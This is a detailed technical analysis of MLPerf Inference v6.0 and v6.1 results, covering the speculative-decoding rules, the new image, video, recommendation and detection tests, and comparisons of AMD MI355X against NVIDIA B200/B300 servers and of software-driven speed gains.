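| 90% | 3.44 | 10.5 ms | yes |
| 100% | 4 | 9.0 ms | yes |

These are averages, but the MLPerf limit applies to 99% of requests. Answers with unusual wording are the most likely to miss it, because the guesses often fail on them.

The gain shrinks or disappears with large batches, because the GPU's arithmetic units are already busy and checking three guesses for each user adds to their work. If that stretched a step from 100 to 350 milliseconds, even 2.95 tokens per pass would mean 119 milliseconds per token, compared with 100 without drafting. NVIDIA, which drafted up to three extra tokens in its DeepSeek-R1 entry, gives the same reason for using the technique at high interactivity. In mixture-of-experts models, the guessed tokens may also need different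 experts, in which case the GPU has to fetch more parameters to check them.

Speculative decoding does not, in principle, change what the main model writes. If the software always takes the main model's likeliest token, the text is the same as without drafting. If it picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, it needs a slightly different rule. For example, if the draft component offers one guess and the main model gives that token a probability of 70%, the software accepts it 70% of the time and otherwise draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Each token is then exactly as likely to appear as it would be without the guess. AMD calls the technique lossless, and vLLM (2026) also describes it as preserving the main model's behaviour. A faulty implementation can still reduce accuracy, so MLCommons kept the full accuracy test for the interactive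 scenario.

### The rules for drafting

The speed-up depends on how well the draft component guesses, which has little to do with the hardware. There are also many kinds of drafter. AMD lists separate small models, extra prediction heads on the main model, and methods that draft from the main model's internal features, while vLLM compares five methods in current use. If every submitter had used its own drafter, the test would have partly compared drafters.

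MLCommons therefore requires all submitters to use R1's multi-token prediction head, a small add-on from DeepSeek that guesses tokens beyond the next one. They must run it in the style of EAGLE, a drafting method in which the head works from the main model's internal vectors and builds each guess on the one before. The settings are three draft steps with one candidate at each, as in the example above.

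Submitters may not train the head further, whether by continued pre-training or fine-tuning. Otherwise, someone could train it on DeepSeek-R1's own answers to questions like those in the test. With the invented timings above, raising the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 100% would increase each user's speed by 36% on the same chip. The accuracy test would not reveal the extra training, because the main model's answers would be the same.

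The rules also forbid quantising the head, which means storing its parameters in a smaller number format. Submitters may quantise the main model. The ban on quantising the head keeps the quality of the guesses the same for everyone, but makes drafting slightly slower. It isn't needed for accuracy, because the main model corrects bad guesses.

Finally, submitters may not manipulate the acceptance rate, for example by having the software accept guesses that the main model would have rejected. Even honest implementations can differ. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative Decoding*, part of a separate benchmark of AI hardware, warns that serving programs handle acceptance differently, so results from different programs are not directly comparable. MLPerf's rules remove the largest sources of such differences, but submitters still write or choose their own serving software.

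This uniformity makes the test somewhat less realistic. An operator with a steady stream of similar requests can train a draft head on its own traffic and use as many draft steps as work best, so it could gain more from speculative decoding than MLPerf allows any submitter to show. It could also gain less, if its users' requests lead to less predictable text than mathematics and code.

MLCommons allowed speculative decoding only for the DeepSeek-R1 interactive scenario. Systems running GPT-OSS 120B have to meet their interactive limit with ordinary decoding, which is easier because the model uses few parameters per token.

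## The new tests for product images, video, recommendations and object detection

The other four tests new in v6.0, three for data centres and one for edge systems, produce little or no text.

| Test | Input | Output | Scenarios in v6.0 | Main strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | a product's photo, title and description, with possible categories | category, brand, whether second-hand | offline, server | image processing, uneven requests |
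| Wan 2.2 | a written description of a scene | a five-second video | offline, single stream | arithmetic |
| DLRMv3 | a user's history and 2,000 candidate items | a probability for each item | offline, server | memory capacity, moving data |
| YOLOv11 Large | a photo | labelled boxes around objects | offline, single stream, multistream | feeding images to the chip |

### Qwen3-VL and Shopify's catalogue

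Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. The e-commerce company Shopify supplied 48,289 product records for it to classify. The model has to return its answer as JSON, a structured format that other software can read. In the example MLCommons published, a German listing describes a cyclist's vest with indicator lights. The model picks sport safety lights from eight possible categories, which also include turn signals for cars and LED collars for pets. Some descriptions also contain stray web code, so the model has to extract the useful parts.

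Only the category counts towards accuracy, so a system that often got the brand wrong could still pass. Shopify's categories form a tree, and a near miss earns partial credit through a measure called hierarchical F1:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of predicted levels that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true levels that the model predicted. Suppose the right answer is "Cameras & Optics > Cameras > Video Cameras > Drone Video Cameras" and the model picks cinema video cameras. Three of the four levels match, so $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all 0.75. If the model had stopped at "Cameras", $P$ would be 1, $R$ would be 0.5 and $F$ would be 0.67. Invalid JSON scores zero. Over the whole dataset, a system must reach 0.7824, which is 99% of the original model's average over ten runs.

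The server scenario allows 12 seconds for the complete answer, again at the 99th percentile. It simulates surges in demand such as Black Friday, while the offline scenario simulates Shopify's routine batch processing. The answers are very short, so most of the computation probably goes to processing the photo and text. Red Hat found that the wide range of image resolutions makes scheduling hard and stresses the vision encoder, which turns a picture into tokens.

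The best scores that NVIDIA lists for its platform, 79 products a second offline and 68 in the server scenario, match Red Hat's results on eight B200 GPUs. Shopify's system processes 40 million products a day, or about 460 a second. Six of these eight-GPU servers could classify products at that rate, although Shopify's system also does other work, including standardising titles and summarising reviews.

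In v6.1, MLCommons added an interactive scenario with a limit of 1.5 seconds. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a best result for eight B300 GPUs of 13 queries a second in this scenario, compared with 116 in the server scenario.

### Wan 2.2 and video generation

Wan 2.2, also from Alibaba, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise, guided by the user's description, and removes some of it until a clear video remains. MLCommons (2026) describes a pipeline of three models. A text encoder from Google turns the description into numbers. The diffusion model then removes noise from a compressed version of the video in 20 steps, and a decoder expands the result into 81 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about five seconds of video.

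The diffusion model works on all the frames at once. It has two experts but no router. One expert handles the early, noisy steps and the other handles the rest. NVIDIA's post on its April results gives the model's size as 4 billion parameters, almost certainly a typo for 14 billion. MLCommons gives 14 billion, as does AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, an index of the company's engineering articles. The "A14B" in the model's name also suggests 14 billion active parameters, since the A in Qwen's "A22B" stands for active. Only one expert works at a time, so a system has to store roughly 28 billion parameters in total.

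According to MLCommons, the compressed video has 19,320 positions, and the model processes all of them in every step. The GPU therefore uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of positions, whereas in a language model's decode phase it uses each one for one token per user. This makes arithmetic the bottleneck, and memory bandwidth matters much less.

NVIDIA's best April scores were 21 seconds for one video and 0.059 videos a second offline, or one every 17 seconds. The two figures are close because a single video already gives the GPUs plenty to do, so batching adds little. The April scores may come from different machines, but the v6.1 results include both scenarios on the same type of server:

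| System in v6.1 | One video alone | Offline | Time per video offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 GPUs | 17.98 s | 0.078 videos/s | 12.8 s |
| 72 GB300 GPUs | 5.81 s | 0.655 videos/s | 1.5 s |

Nine times as many GPUs generate 8.4 times as many videos in the same time in the offline scenario, but they generate a single video only 3.1 times as fast. This is because GPUs working on the same video have to exchange data, while in the offline scenario they can work on separate videos. The fastest v6.1 result for a single video, 5.73 seconds on 72 of NVIDIA's older GB200 GPUs, is still only slightly longer than the clip's playing time. These times are for 20 steps, because MLCommons reduced the number to keep the test practical. Using 40 steps for better pictures would take nearly twice as long.

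The single-stream scenario replaces the server scenario because many systems need minutes to generate each video. Under a steady flow of requests, most of the measured delay would be queueing time, which is a poor measure of the hardware. MLCommons expects to add a server scenario once systems can generate a video in seconds. AMD also entered this test in April, running the model in a 16-bit format on eight MI355X GPUs, according to Arunachalam and colleagues.

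Many different videos can satisfy the same prompt, so the results are scored with a set of programs called VBench. The full suite has 16 measures and about 950 prompts, and generating all the videos took over 80 hours. MLCommons kept 248 prompts and six measures, including smooth motion and whether the subject stays consistent. The speed run uses 100 of those prompts. The reference model's average score is 70.48, and a submission needs at least 69.77. Because the target is an average, a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. MLCommons also fixed the starting noise and checked that the scores stayed stable on both NVIDIA and AMD hardware.

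### DLRMv3 and the terabyte table

DLRM stands for deep learning recommendation model. Large platforms usually recommend items in two stages. A fast model retrieves a small set of candidates from the whole catalogue, and a slower one ranks them by how likely the user is to click, like or watch. DLRMv3 covers the ranking stage, as did its predecessor, DLRM-DCNv2.

The older model described each user and item by a fixed set of features and combined them. DLRMv3 instead reads the user's past interactions in order, much as a language model reads a sentence, so it can pick up that somebody who looked at tents last week is looking at sleeping bags now. The design comes from Meta's *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), which recasts ranking and retrieval as sequence tasks and introduces a modified form of attention for them, called HSTU. MLCommons compares the two generations:

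| | DLRM-DCNv2 | DLRMv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookups per candidate | 214 | about 7,000 |
| Embedding tables | 26, with 200 million rows in all | 1, with 1 billion rows |
| Numbers in each row | 128 | 512 |
| Size of the tables | about 50 GB | 1 TB |
| Stated operations per candidate | 40 million | 260 billion |

An embedding table holds one row of learned numbers for every item, and the model must look up an item's row before it can process the item. A billion rows of 512 numbers at two bytes each take up 1.02 TB. No GPU in the round has more than 288 GB, so the table must be split across at least four GPUs or kept in the server's ordinary memory. Lookups are also poorly suited to a chip built for multiplication, because they involve almost no arithmetic and each one fetches about a kilobyte from an unpredictable location in memory.

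MLCommons' reference program keeps the table in ordinary memory. In its test on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, an average request took 60 milliseconds, including 3 for lookups, 15 for copying data to the GPUs and 26 for GPU computation. NVIDIA's entry used a cache that uses the GPU to speed up lookups.

The 6,500-fold rise in computation exaggerates the increase per candidate, because the 260 billion operations are mostly for encoding the user's history, which the system does once before reusing the result for all 2,000 candidates. Divided among the candidates, that is 130 million operations each, about three times the old figure, plus the work of scoring each candidate. MLCommons says that the figure is a normalisation, but its conclusion repeats the 6,500 without the explanation.

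A submitter can also keep the encoded history for the same user's next request, which MLCommons estimates would remove 80–90% of the repeated computation. This is allowed despite the general ban on reusing answers, because the system stores intermediate results and still computes every prediction. To make the reuse realistic, requests carry timestamps and the system must serve earlier ones first. LoadGen doesn't enforce this order, so submitters must enforce it in their own software.

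NVIDIA's best April scores were 104,637 queries a second offline and 99,997 in the server scenario, where 99% of requests must finish within 80 milliseconds. MLCommons' reference program processed 1,000 queries a second on the eight H100s, with a 99th-percentile latency of 82 milliseconds, just over the limit. MLCommons deliberately left that program unoptimised, so the hundredfold gap doesn't measure progress in chips.

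The data are synthetic because MLCommons knew of no public dataset with long histories, a billion items and tastes that change over time. A program simulates five million users, each with four favourite categories out of 128. Accuracy on such data shows only that a system computes the model correctly. Submissions must stay within 99.9% of the reference on three measures. The reference gets 69.65% of predictions right. It ranks a random item that the user wanted above a random unwanted one 78.66% of the time, and its prediction error is 86.69% of what always guessing the average rate would give. Synthetic data are less reliable for measuring speed, because the benefit of a cache depends on how often the same users and items come up, which in this test depends on the simulation.

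### YOLOv11 Large at the edge

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") models find and label all the objects in an image in a single pass, while older detectors first proposed regions and then classified them. Ultralytics, which develops the current versions, released YOLO11 in September 2024 and has since released YOLO26. In v6.0, the large variant of YOLO11 replaces RetinaNet, an older detector that few people still develop.

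The model has 25.3 million parameters, far fewer than the others. It takes up about 50 MB at 16 bits, so memory is hardly a concern. MLCommons (2026) says it chose the model partly to stress-test interconnects and data loading.

The images come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photos with objects in 80 categories. Some carry non-commercial licences, so MLCommons kept only 1,525 of the 5,000 validation images. The test scores each predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is offset sideways by 10 pixels, the result is 0.82. The test applies ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would count as correct at seven of them. The final score, mean average precision, also accounts for missed objects and false alarms.

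Ultralytics reports a score of 53.4% for the model. Submitters can aim for 99% of that score (52.9%) or the default of 95% (50.7%). The default leaves room for low-precision number formats, but it is generous. MLCommons preferred this model to the older YOLOv8 partly because YOLOv8 scored 52.9%, and a default submission is allowed to lose more than five times the difference between the two models.

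### What outside contributors added

Shopify and Meta gave MLPerf data and models that chipmakers could not easily have produced themselves. Shopify's records are as messy as real listings, and its staff helped define a task the company runs every day. Meta contributed a model design like those large platforms now use, the program that generates the data, and a trained terabyte-sized model. Of the ten contributors MLCommons names for DLRMv3, nine work at Meta and one is at Stanford. Neither company submitted results in April, so neither had a reason to favor its own score. But both buy or rent a lot of hardware, and they gain if every chipmaker spends months tuning for their kind of work.

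Ultralytics played a more passive role. The test uses its model, published score and code, but none of its staff are among the people MLCommons thanks. Alibaba's staff are also absent from the 23 people thanked for the Qwen3-VL test, who include nine from NVIDIA, three from Red Hat and one each from AMD and Intel.

A head start is easiest to see in the product-image test. Shopify's dataset came out on 12 December 2025 and submissions closed on 13 February 2026, so outsiders had nine weeks to work with it. Michael Goin and Harika Pothina, two of the Red Hat engineers whom MLCommons thanks, also co-wrote Red Hat's article about its leading result. Red Hat's entry and the reference implementation both use vLLM. None of this is improper, and the software is open to everyone.

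Design choices can also unintentionally favour one maker's chips. The reference package for Wan 2.2 includes NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, and Meta's team trained the DLRMv3 model on eight NVIDIA B200s, so other chipmakers may have to adapt code before tuning it. However, the DLRMv3 team dropped part of Meta's original attention design because it ran slowly on many processors. This made the test fairer to different chips but somewhat less realistic.

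In April, only NVIDIA's platform had results on every new datacentre test. Early involvement may have helped, but so would a larger engineering staff. The Decoder notes that AMD entered no result for Qwen3-VL, although AMD's Hodak is among those thanked for that test. By September AMD had results for DLRMv3 as well as Wan 2.2, but its summary of v6.1 still lists none for Qwen3-VL.

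## Eight-GPU servers compared: AMD's MI355X against NVIDIA's B200 and B300

In April, AMD entered a single server of eight MI355X GPUs in three tests: Llama 2 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Wan 2.2. Eight-GPU servers with NVIDIA's B200 or B300 have scores on the same tests, so AMD and NVIDIA are easiest to compare at this size. In AMD's announcement, which Digital Terminal reprinted, the MI355X beats the B200 in three of six comparisons and ties in a fourth, and it beats the B300 in one of six. The Llama 2 70B figures agree with the published scores. The GPT-OSS figures depend heavily on which NVIDIA servers AMD picked, and most of AMD's advantage disappears against the best ones.

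### The three chips

The MI355X is the faster, liquid-cooled version of two GPUs that AMD built on its CDNA 4 architecture. According to TechRadar's *AMD unveils puzzling new MI355X AI GPU*, it has eight compute dies with a total of 256 active compute units, and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. It has 288 GB of memory, while NVIDIA's results tables list 180 GB for the B200 and 270 GB for the B300. AMD says a single MI355X can hold a model of up to 520 billion parameters. At four bits each, these would take up 260 GB and leave little room for users' KV caches.

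Besides having more memory than the B200, the B300 belongs to a generation that NVIDIA says has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit arithmetic throughput and runs attention layers twice as fast.

AMD's chip can do up to 10 petaflops (10 million billion operations a second) in either 4-bit or 6-bit formats, but only about 5 in 8-bit formats. Using 6-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones takes 50% more memory but reduces rounding error without slowing the arithmetic. However, AMD used 4-bit parameters for both language models in April.

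### How MXFP4 works

AMD's 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores numbers in blocks of 32. Each number gets four bits, and the whole block shares one 8-bit scale factor, which is always a power of two. The chip recovers a number by multiplying the two:

$$x_i \approx 2^k \cdot q_i, \qquad q_i \in \{0, \pm 0.5, \pm 1, \pm 1.5, \pm 2, \pm 3, \pm 4, \pm 6\}$$

Here $q_i$ is the 4-bit number and $k$ is the exponent that all 32 numbers share. The scale factor adds a quarter of a bit per number. At 4.25 bits each, the parameters of Llama 2 70B would take up about 37 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits.

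The software chooses $k$ so that the largest number in the block lands near the top of the range. Suppose that number is 0.090. A suitable $k$ is −6, which makes the scale factor 1/64, and four numbers from the block (invented for this example) come out as follows:

| Original | Divided by 1/64 | Stored as | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.094 |
| 0.040 | 2.56 | 3 | 0.047 |
| 0.020 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.023 |
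| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Losing the smallest number usually does little harm. A single unusually large number is worse, because it makes rounding coarser for the whole block. If this block also contained 0.7, $k$ would have to rise to −3. Then 0.090 and 0.040 would both be rounded to 0.0625, and 0.020 would be rounded to zero. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale factor, so an outlier affects fewer other numbers, but the format takes 4.5 bits per number.

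The model file names in the guide by Arunachalam and colleagues show where AMD used MXFP4. For Llama 2 70B, AMD stored the parameters and intermediate results in MXFP4 and the KV cache in 8 bits. For GPT-OSS, only the parameters are in MXFP4. The intermediate results are in 8 bits, so the arithmetic probably runs at the slower 8-bit rate.

Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026), commissioned by AMD, found the same throughput at both of Llama 2 70B's minimum accuracy levels, 99% and 99.9%, so the 4-bit version evidently meets the stricter one without slowing down. However, the accuracy test measures only word overlap, as the Llama 3.1 8B test does.

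### The scores

The MI355X scores below come from the logs in AMD's guide. The B200 and B300 scores are the best that NVIDIA lists for eight GPUs, regardless of who submitted them. All scores are in tokens per second.

| Test and scenario | MI355X | Best B200 | Best B300 | AMD's claim (B200 / B300) | Against the best (B200 / B300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 103,480 | 104,572 | 112,954 | 100% / 92% | 99% / 92% |
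| Llama 2 70B, server | 100,282 | 103,627 | 108,392 | 97% / 93% | 97% / 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 73,608 | 61,300 | 70,724 | 119% / 104% | 120% / 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 95,004 | 93,071 | 111,496 | 111% / 91% | 102% / 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 82,136 | 87,444 | 110,655 | 115% / 82% | 94% / 74% |

On Llama 2 70B, AMD's claims match the best scores to within a percentage point. The choice of baseline hardly matters on this test, because submitters have tuned their systems for it for years and their results have converged. Soterra Labs' *MLPerf Results*, a copy of the v5.1 table, lists ten offline scores for eight B200s, and nine of them are between 98,608 and 102,909.

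AMD's clearest win is in the interactive scenario, which requires 99% of requests to get their first token within 450 milliseconds and later tokens within 40 milliseconds each. The server scenario allows 2 seconds and 200 milliseconds. AMD tuned its machine to run just under the interactive limits, with logged latencies of 448 and 38.9 milliseconds.

The batches had to be much smaller in the interactive run. Multiplying the completion rate by the average time per request, using figures from the logs, gives about 14,600 requests in progress at once in the server run and 2,600 in the interactive run. Despite this drop, the MI355X lost only 27% of its throughput, while the best B300 score fell by 35% and the best B200 score by 41%.

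Neither company explains the difference. The larger memory is probably not the cause, since the interactive run needs far less memory than the server run. AMD may have better software for small batches on this model, or NVIDIA's partners may have put less work into an old test.

### Which B200?

GPT-OSS was new to the benchmark in April, and results on the same chip varied much more. With eight B200s and vLLM, Red Hat got 93,071 tokens a second offline and 71,588 in the server scenario. Nebius, using eight B200s and NVIDIA's TensorRT software, got 85,921 and 87,444, making it 22% faster in the server scenario. Red Hat says this was its first entry of the model on that infrastructure, and that early tests with a different split of the model across GPUs gave 9% more.

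Both of AMD's B200 percentages fit the lower of these two scores. AMD's offline score is 111% of Nebius' and its server score is 115% of Red Hat's. With one submitter as the baseline throughout, the picture changes:

| Baseline for eight B200s | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's claim | 111% | 115% |
| Nebius | 111% | 94% |
| Red Hat | 102% | 115% |
| Best in each scenario | 102% | 94% |

AMD may not have cherry-picked its baselines, though it looks that way. It could have used a third entry that scored close to the lower figure in both scenarios, and NVIDIA's own is an obvious candidate. The B300 figures give this some support. AMD's 91% and 82% imply baselines of roughly 104,400 offline and 100,200 in the server scenario. Nebius says its B300 server ranked fifth in both, with 106,885 and 100,437, so AMD's baseline was around fifth place or lower. Always comparing against NVIDIA's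 own machines would be a defensible rule, but on GPT-OSS several partners got higher results from NVIDIA's chips.

For somebody choosing between the MI355X and the B200, the best available B200 score is the more useful baseline, because a buyer can use the better software too. It favours NVIDIA slightly, since more companies submitted on NVIDIA's hardware and the best of many entries tends to beat a single one. Even allowing for this, the MI355X leads by only 2% offline, which is too small to mean much under MLPerf's own tolerances, and trails by 6% in the server scenario. On GPT-OSS, the MI355X and B200 are roughly level, and the B300 is well ahead of both.

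AMD's guide also lists an interactive run of GPT-OSS among its entries, but the announcement has no score for it. The best B200 score in that scenario is 13,155 tokens a second and the best B300 score is 26,006.

SemiAnalysis ran its own benchmark, which feeds the model about 8,000 tokens and asks for 1,000. At 104 tokens a second for each user, the B200 produced 41% more per chip than the MI355X. At 238 tokens a second, it produced 3.5 times as much. The absolute figures aren't comparable with MLPerf's, and both speeds are well above MLPerf's interactive minimum. Still, the B200's lead grew with speed, the opposite of the trend on Llama 2 70B, so AMD's interactive lead on that model is probably a poor guide to how the MI355X handles a mixture-of-experts model when users need fast output.

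### Where the 3.1-fold gain came from

AMD also compares the MI355X with its own previous chip, the MI325X. On Llama 2 70B in the server scenario, eight MI355Xs produced 100,282 tokens a second in v6.0, 3.1 times the 32,028 that eight MI325Xs produced in v5.1. AMD calls this "a meaningful jump in six months". But the MI325X ran the model in an 8-bit format, and the MI355X already had a score in v5.1, so the increase combines the effects of a new chip, a smaller number format and newer software.

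The offline scores allow a partial separation because AMD tested the MI355X offline in both rounds. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* reports the earlier score, which AMD entered in the open division.

| Llama 2 70B offline, eight GPUs | Tokens per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| MI325X, 8-bit, v5.1 | 34,555 | |
| MI355X, 4-bit, v5.1 | 93,045 | 2.69 times |
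| MI355X, 4-bit, v6.0 | 103,480 | 1.11 times |

Most of the gain had therefore occurred by September 2025. The chip and the format stayed the same over the six months to April, so the further gain of about 11% came from software and tuning.

It's harder to divide the factor of 2.69 between the chip and the format. Principled Technologies points out that the MI355X's peak speed is twice as high in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic. If real throughput also doubled, the new chip would account for the remaining factor of 1.35. But the format's contribution could be smaller than two, because AMD kept the KV cache in eight bits and reading it got no faster, or larger, because smaller parameters free memory for larger batches. If the format contributed a factor of 1.6, the chip would account for 1.68. An 8-bit run on the MI355X would settle the question, but AMD used four bits for this model in both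 rounds.

The server ratio is slightly higher than the offline one because the older system lost more under latency limits. The MI325X kept 93% of its offline throughput in the server scenario and the MI355X kept 97%. On the doubling assumption, the 3.1-fold gain breaks down roughly as

$$3.1 \approx \underbrace{2.0}_{\text{format}} \times \underbrace{1.35}_{\text{chip}} \times \underbrace{1.11}_{\text{software}} \times \underbrace{1.05}_{\text{smaller loss to latency limits}}$$

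The change of round seems to have made little difference. MangoBoost, a company that makes serving software, scored 31,672 on the MI325X in v5.1 and 31,889 in v6.0, a gain of less than 1%. Principled Technologies compares the v6.0 score with Dell's MI355X score of 96,734 in the same round and gets a ratio of 3.0.

The trade site StorageReview reports larger gains "compared to prior rounds", 4.4-fold offline and 4.8-fold in the server scenario. These ratios imply baselines of about 23,500 and 20,900 tokens a second. Both are below AMD's v5.1 results with the MI300X, the chip before the MI325X, so the comparison probably uses a round earlier than v5.1 and spans two generations of hardware.

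### The video result in the open division

On Wan 2.2, AMD claims 93% of the B200's speed and 87% of the B300's for generating one video at a time. The result is in the open division because AMD entered only the single-stream scenario, and the closed division also requires the offline scenario. AMD says the single-stream run itself met all the closed division's rules and can be compared directly with closed results.

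That argument is reasonable, because AMD's entry was in the open division for lacking a second test, not for changing the model, and other companies could inspect the logs. But entering only one scenario let AMD spend all its tuning time on it, while closed-division submitters had to prepare both.

The best times NVIDIA lists are 25 seconds for eight B200s, on its own server, and 21 seconds for eight B300s, on another company's. If AMD used the 25-second result as its B200 baseline, its own time was about 27 seconds. The 87% figure would then imply a B300 time of around 23 seconds. Against the 21-second machine, the MI355X would be only about 78% as fast. These estimates are approximate because the times are rounded, but they again suggest that AMD did not use the fastest B300 entry.

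AMD kept tuning after the deadline and published further results, which MLCommons did not verify. In single stream, the MI355X reached 108% of the B200's performance and matched the B300. Offline, it reached 111% of the B200's performance and 88% of the B300's. These figures compare AMD's later runs with scores that its competitors had to freeze at the deadline. NVIDIA's platform also improved, and by v6.1 the best time for eight B300s had fallen to 18 seconds. AMD's later results make it plausible that it ran out of time in April, but they can't be used to rank the systems.

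### Results from AMD's partners

A chipmaker's own score may depend on a hand-picked machine or on engineers customers cannot hire. AMD therefore emphasizes its partners' results. On the MI355X, they came within 4% of AMD's own scores, and some within 1%, including on tests new in this round. Principled Technologies counts five such submissions and puts the largest gap at 3.5%. Dell's server score on Llama 2 70B, used in the comparison above, is 3.5% below AMD's.

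This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one particular server, but weaker evidence that customers would reach them with their own software. AMD publishes ready-made software images and converted models for repeating its runs, and partners who start from these should get similar results. The B200 scores on GPT-OSS differ more, partly because Red Hat and Nebius used different serving software.

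Red Hat also worked with Supermicro on eight MI350Xs, the air-cooled version of the chip, using its usual vLLM setup. Its article gives two different sets of scores for Llama 2 70B. The table lists 91,933 offline and 89,020 server, but the text lists 80,478 and 76,393. The scores in the table are 89% of AMD's MI355X results, and those in the text are 76–78%. Red Hat says to expect about 80%, which is closer to the scores in the text. The MLCommons entry would show which set is official.

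On GPT-OSS, the same hardware reached 64,293 tokens a second offline and 58,373 in the server scenario, or 68% and 71% of AMD's scores on the MI355X. Red Hat reports gains of 20% and 24% after the submission date, which would raise these shares to about 81% and 88%. These gains are unofficial, like AMD's later video results, but they suggest that an outside team needed more than one round of preparation to get the most out of AMD's hardware on a new model.

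### Wider coverage in v6.1

In September's v6.1 round, AMD and its partners submitted results for two tests that had no AMD results in April, DeepSeek-R1 and DLRMv3. AMD also entered Llama 2 70B, GPT-OSS and Wan 2.2 again, and its guide to reproducing the v6.1 runs covers another GPU, the MI350P. In its summary of the round, AMD mentions "several leadership scores" without listing them.

To beat the best v6.1 result for eight B200s in NVIDIA's tables, an eight-GPU MI355X server would have to run DeepSeek-R1 at more than 58,913 tokens a second offline and 56,121 in the server scenario. AMD's larger memory could matter more here than on the smaller models. In MXFP4, DeepSeek-R1 would take up about 356 GB. Two MI355Xs could hold it with 220 GB left for users' caches, while two B200s would have almost nothing left, so each copy of the model would need more than two B200s.

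The extra memory capacity matters less for DLRMv3, since eight B200s have 1.44 TB in total, enough to hold the one-terabyte embedding table. NVIDIA's v6.1 tables contain no scores for that test. NVIDIA's best April results for eight B200s were 10,737 queries a second offline and 10,007 in the server scenario.

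## Software gains on unchanged hardware

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks ran DeepSeek-R1 almost three times as fast in April 2026 as in September 2025, with the same chips. NVIDIA published these figures, in tokens per second for each GPU:

| Test and scenario | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 times |
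| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 times |

A change of number format probably explains little of NVIDIA's gain on DeepSeek-R1, because in v5.1 NVIDIA already stored most of the model's parameters in 4 bits and the KV cache in 8 bits. Such a change does explain much of AMD's 3.1-fold gain on Llama 2 70B.

Nebius achieved the largest gain, but the figure compares machines of different sizes. The September score comes from a full rack of 72 GPUs, while the new score of 8,064 tokens a second per GPU comes from a system with eight GPUs, which produced 64,510 in total. The difference in size matters little, since Nebius also entered a full rack, which produced 575,580 tokens a second, or 7,994 per GPU. That is 2.75 times the September score. Offline, the same rack achieved 1.60 times the September score. NVIDIA's offline figure of 9,821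 is higher than any of Nebius' GB300 scores per GPU, so it must come from another submitter.

### Why the server score had the most room to grow

In September, the GB300 rack lost half of its offline throughput on DeepSeek-R1 once the latency limits applied. Its server score could therefore have doubled without any faster arithmetic. On Llama 3.1 405B, removing the whole loss would have added only about a third. The table shows server throughput as a share of offline throughput, with Nebius' rack as the v6.0 system in the first row:

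| System and test | v5.1 | v6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack, DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 85% |
| GB200 rack, DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 69% |
| GB300 rack, Llama 3.1 405B | 76% | 95% |

The server gain is the offline gain multiplied by the improvement in this share:

$$2.75 \approx \underbrace{1.60}_{\text{offline gain}} \times \underbrace{1.72}_{\text{smaller loss to latency limits}}$$

So slightly more than half of the speed-up came from meeting the limits more efficiently. The new chip doesn't seem to have caused the original loss, since eight H200s, from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, kept only 44% of their offline throughput when NVIDIA ran the test on them. MLCommons did not verify the H200 result.

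DeepSeek-R1 is hard to serve within latency limits because its answers are long and it needs several GPUs. The system has to start answering each new prompt within two seconds without delaying the thousands of answers it is already generating.

### Faster kernels and balanced attention

NVIDIA names two improvements behind the server and offline gains on DeepSeek-R1: faster kernels and better balancing of the attention work.

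A kernel normally reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its output back. If one kernel multiplies a list by a constant and the next adds a second list to the result, the first reads one list and writes one, and the second reads two and writes one, for five transfers in total. A fused kernel does both operations while the numbers are still on the chip, so it reads the two original lists and writes the final one, which takes three transfers and cuts memory traffic by 40%. Fusion helps in every scenario, but most where memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

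Fewer kernels also mean fewer launches. The CPU normally has to start each kernel, and the GPU may sit idle in between. NVIDIA reduced this overhead in v5.1 with CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with a single command from the CPU. Each recording suits only a particular batch or input size, so submitters need many. Lambda made 53 for GPT-OSS 120B in v6.0, including 14 for decode-only steps.

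The second improvement concerns how the GPUs divide the model. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-R1 entries, each GPU runs attention for its own group of users, an arrangement called attention data parallelism. The experts are spread across the GPUs, so each token must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. This exchange happens layer after layer, and a GPU that finishes attention early has to wait for the slowest one.

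Varying prompt lengths make the waiting worse. Suppose, for illustration, that eight GPUs receive prompts totaling 16,000 tokens. If each GPU gets 2,000, they all finish together. If one gets 6,000 and the others share the rest, the step takes roughly three times as long, and most of the GPUs are idle for most of it. The software could wait for more prompts and distribute them evenly, but waiting delays the first token. In v5.1, NVIDIA had a technique for this trade-off called ADP Balance, and it credits better balancing again in v6.0. Better balancing probably helped the server score more than the offline score, since offline software can sort the prompts in advance.

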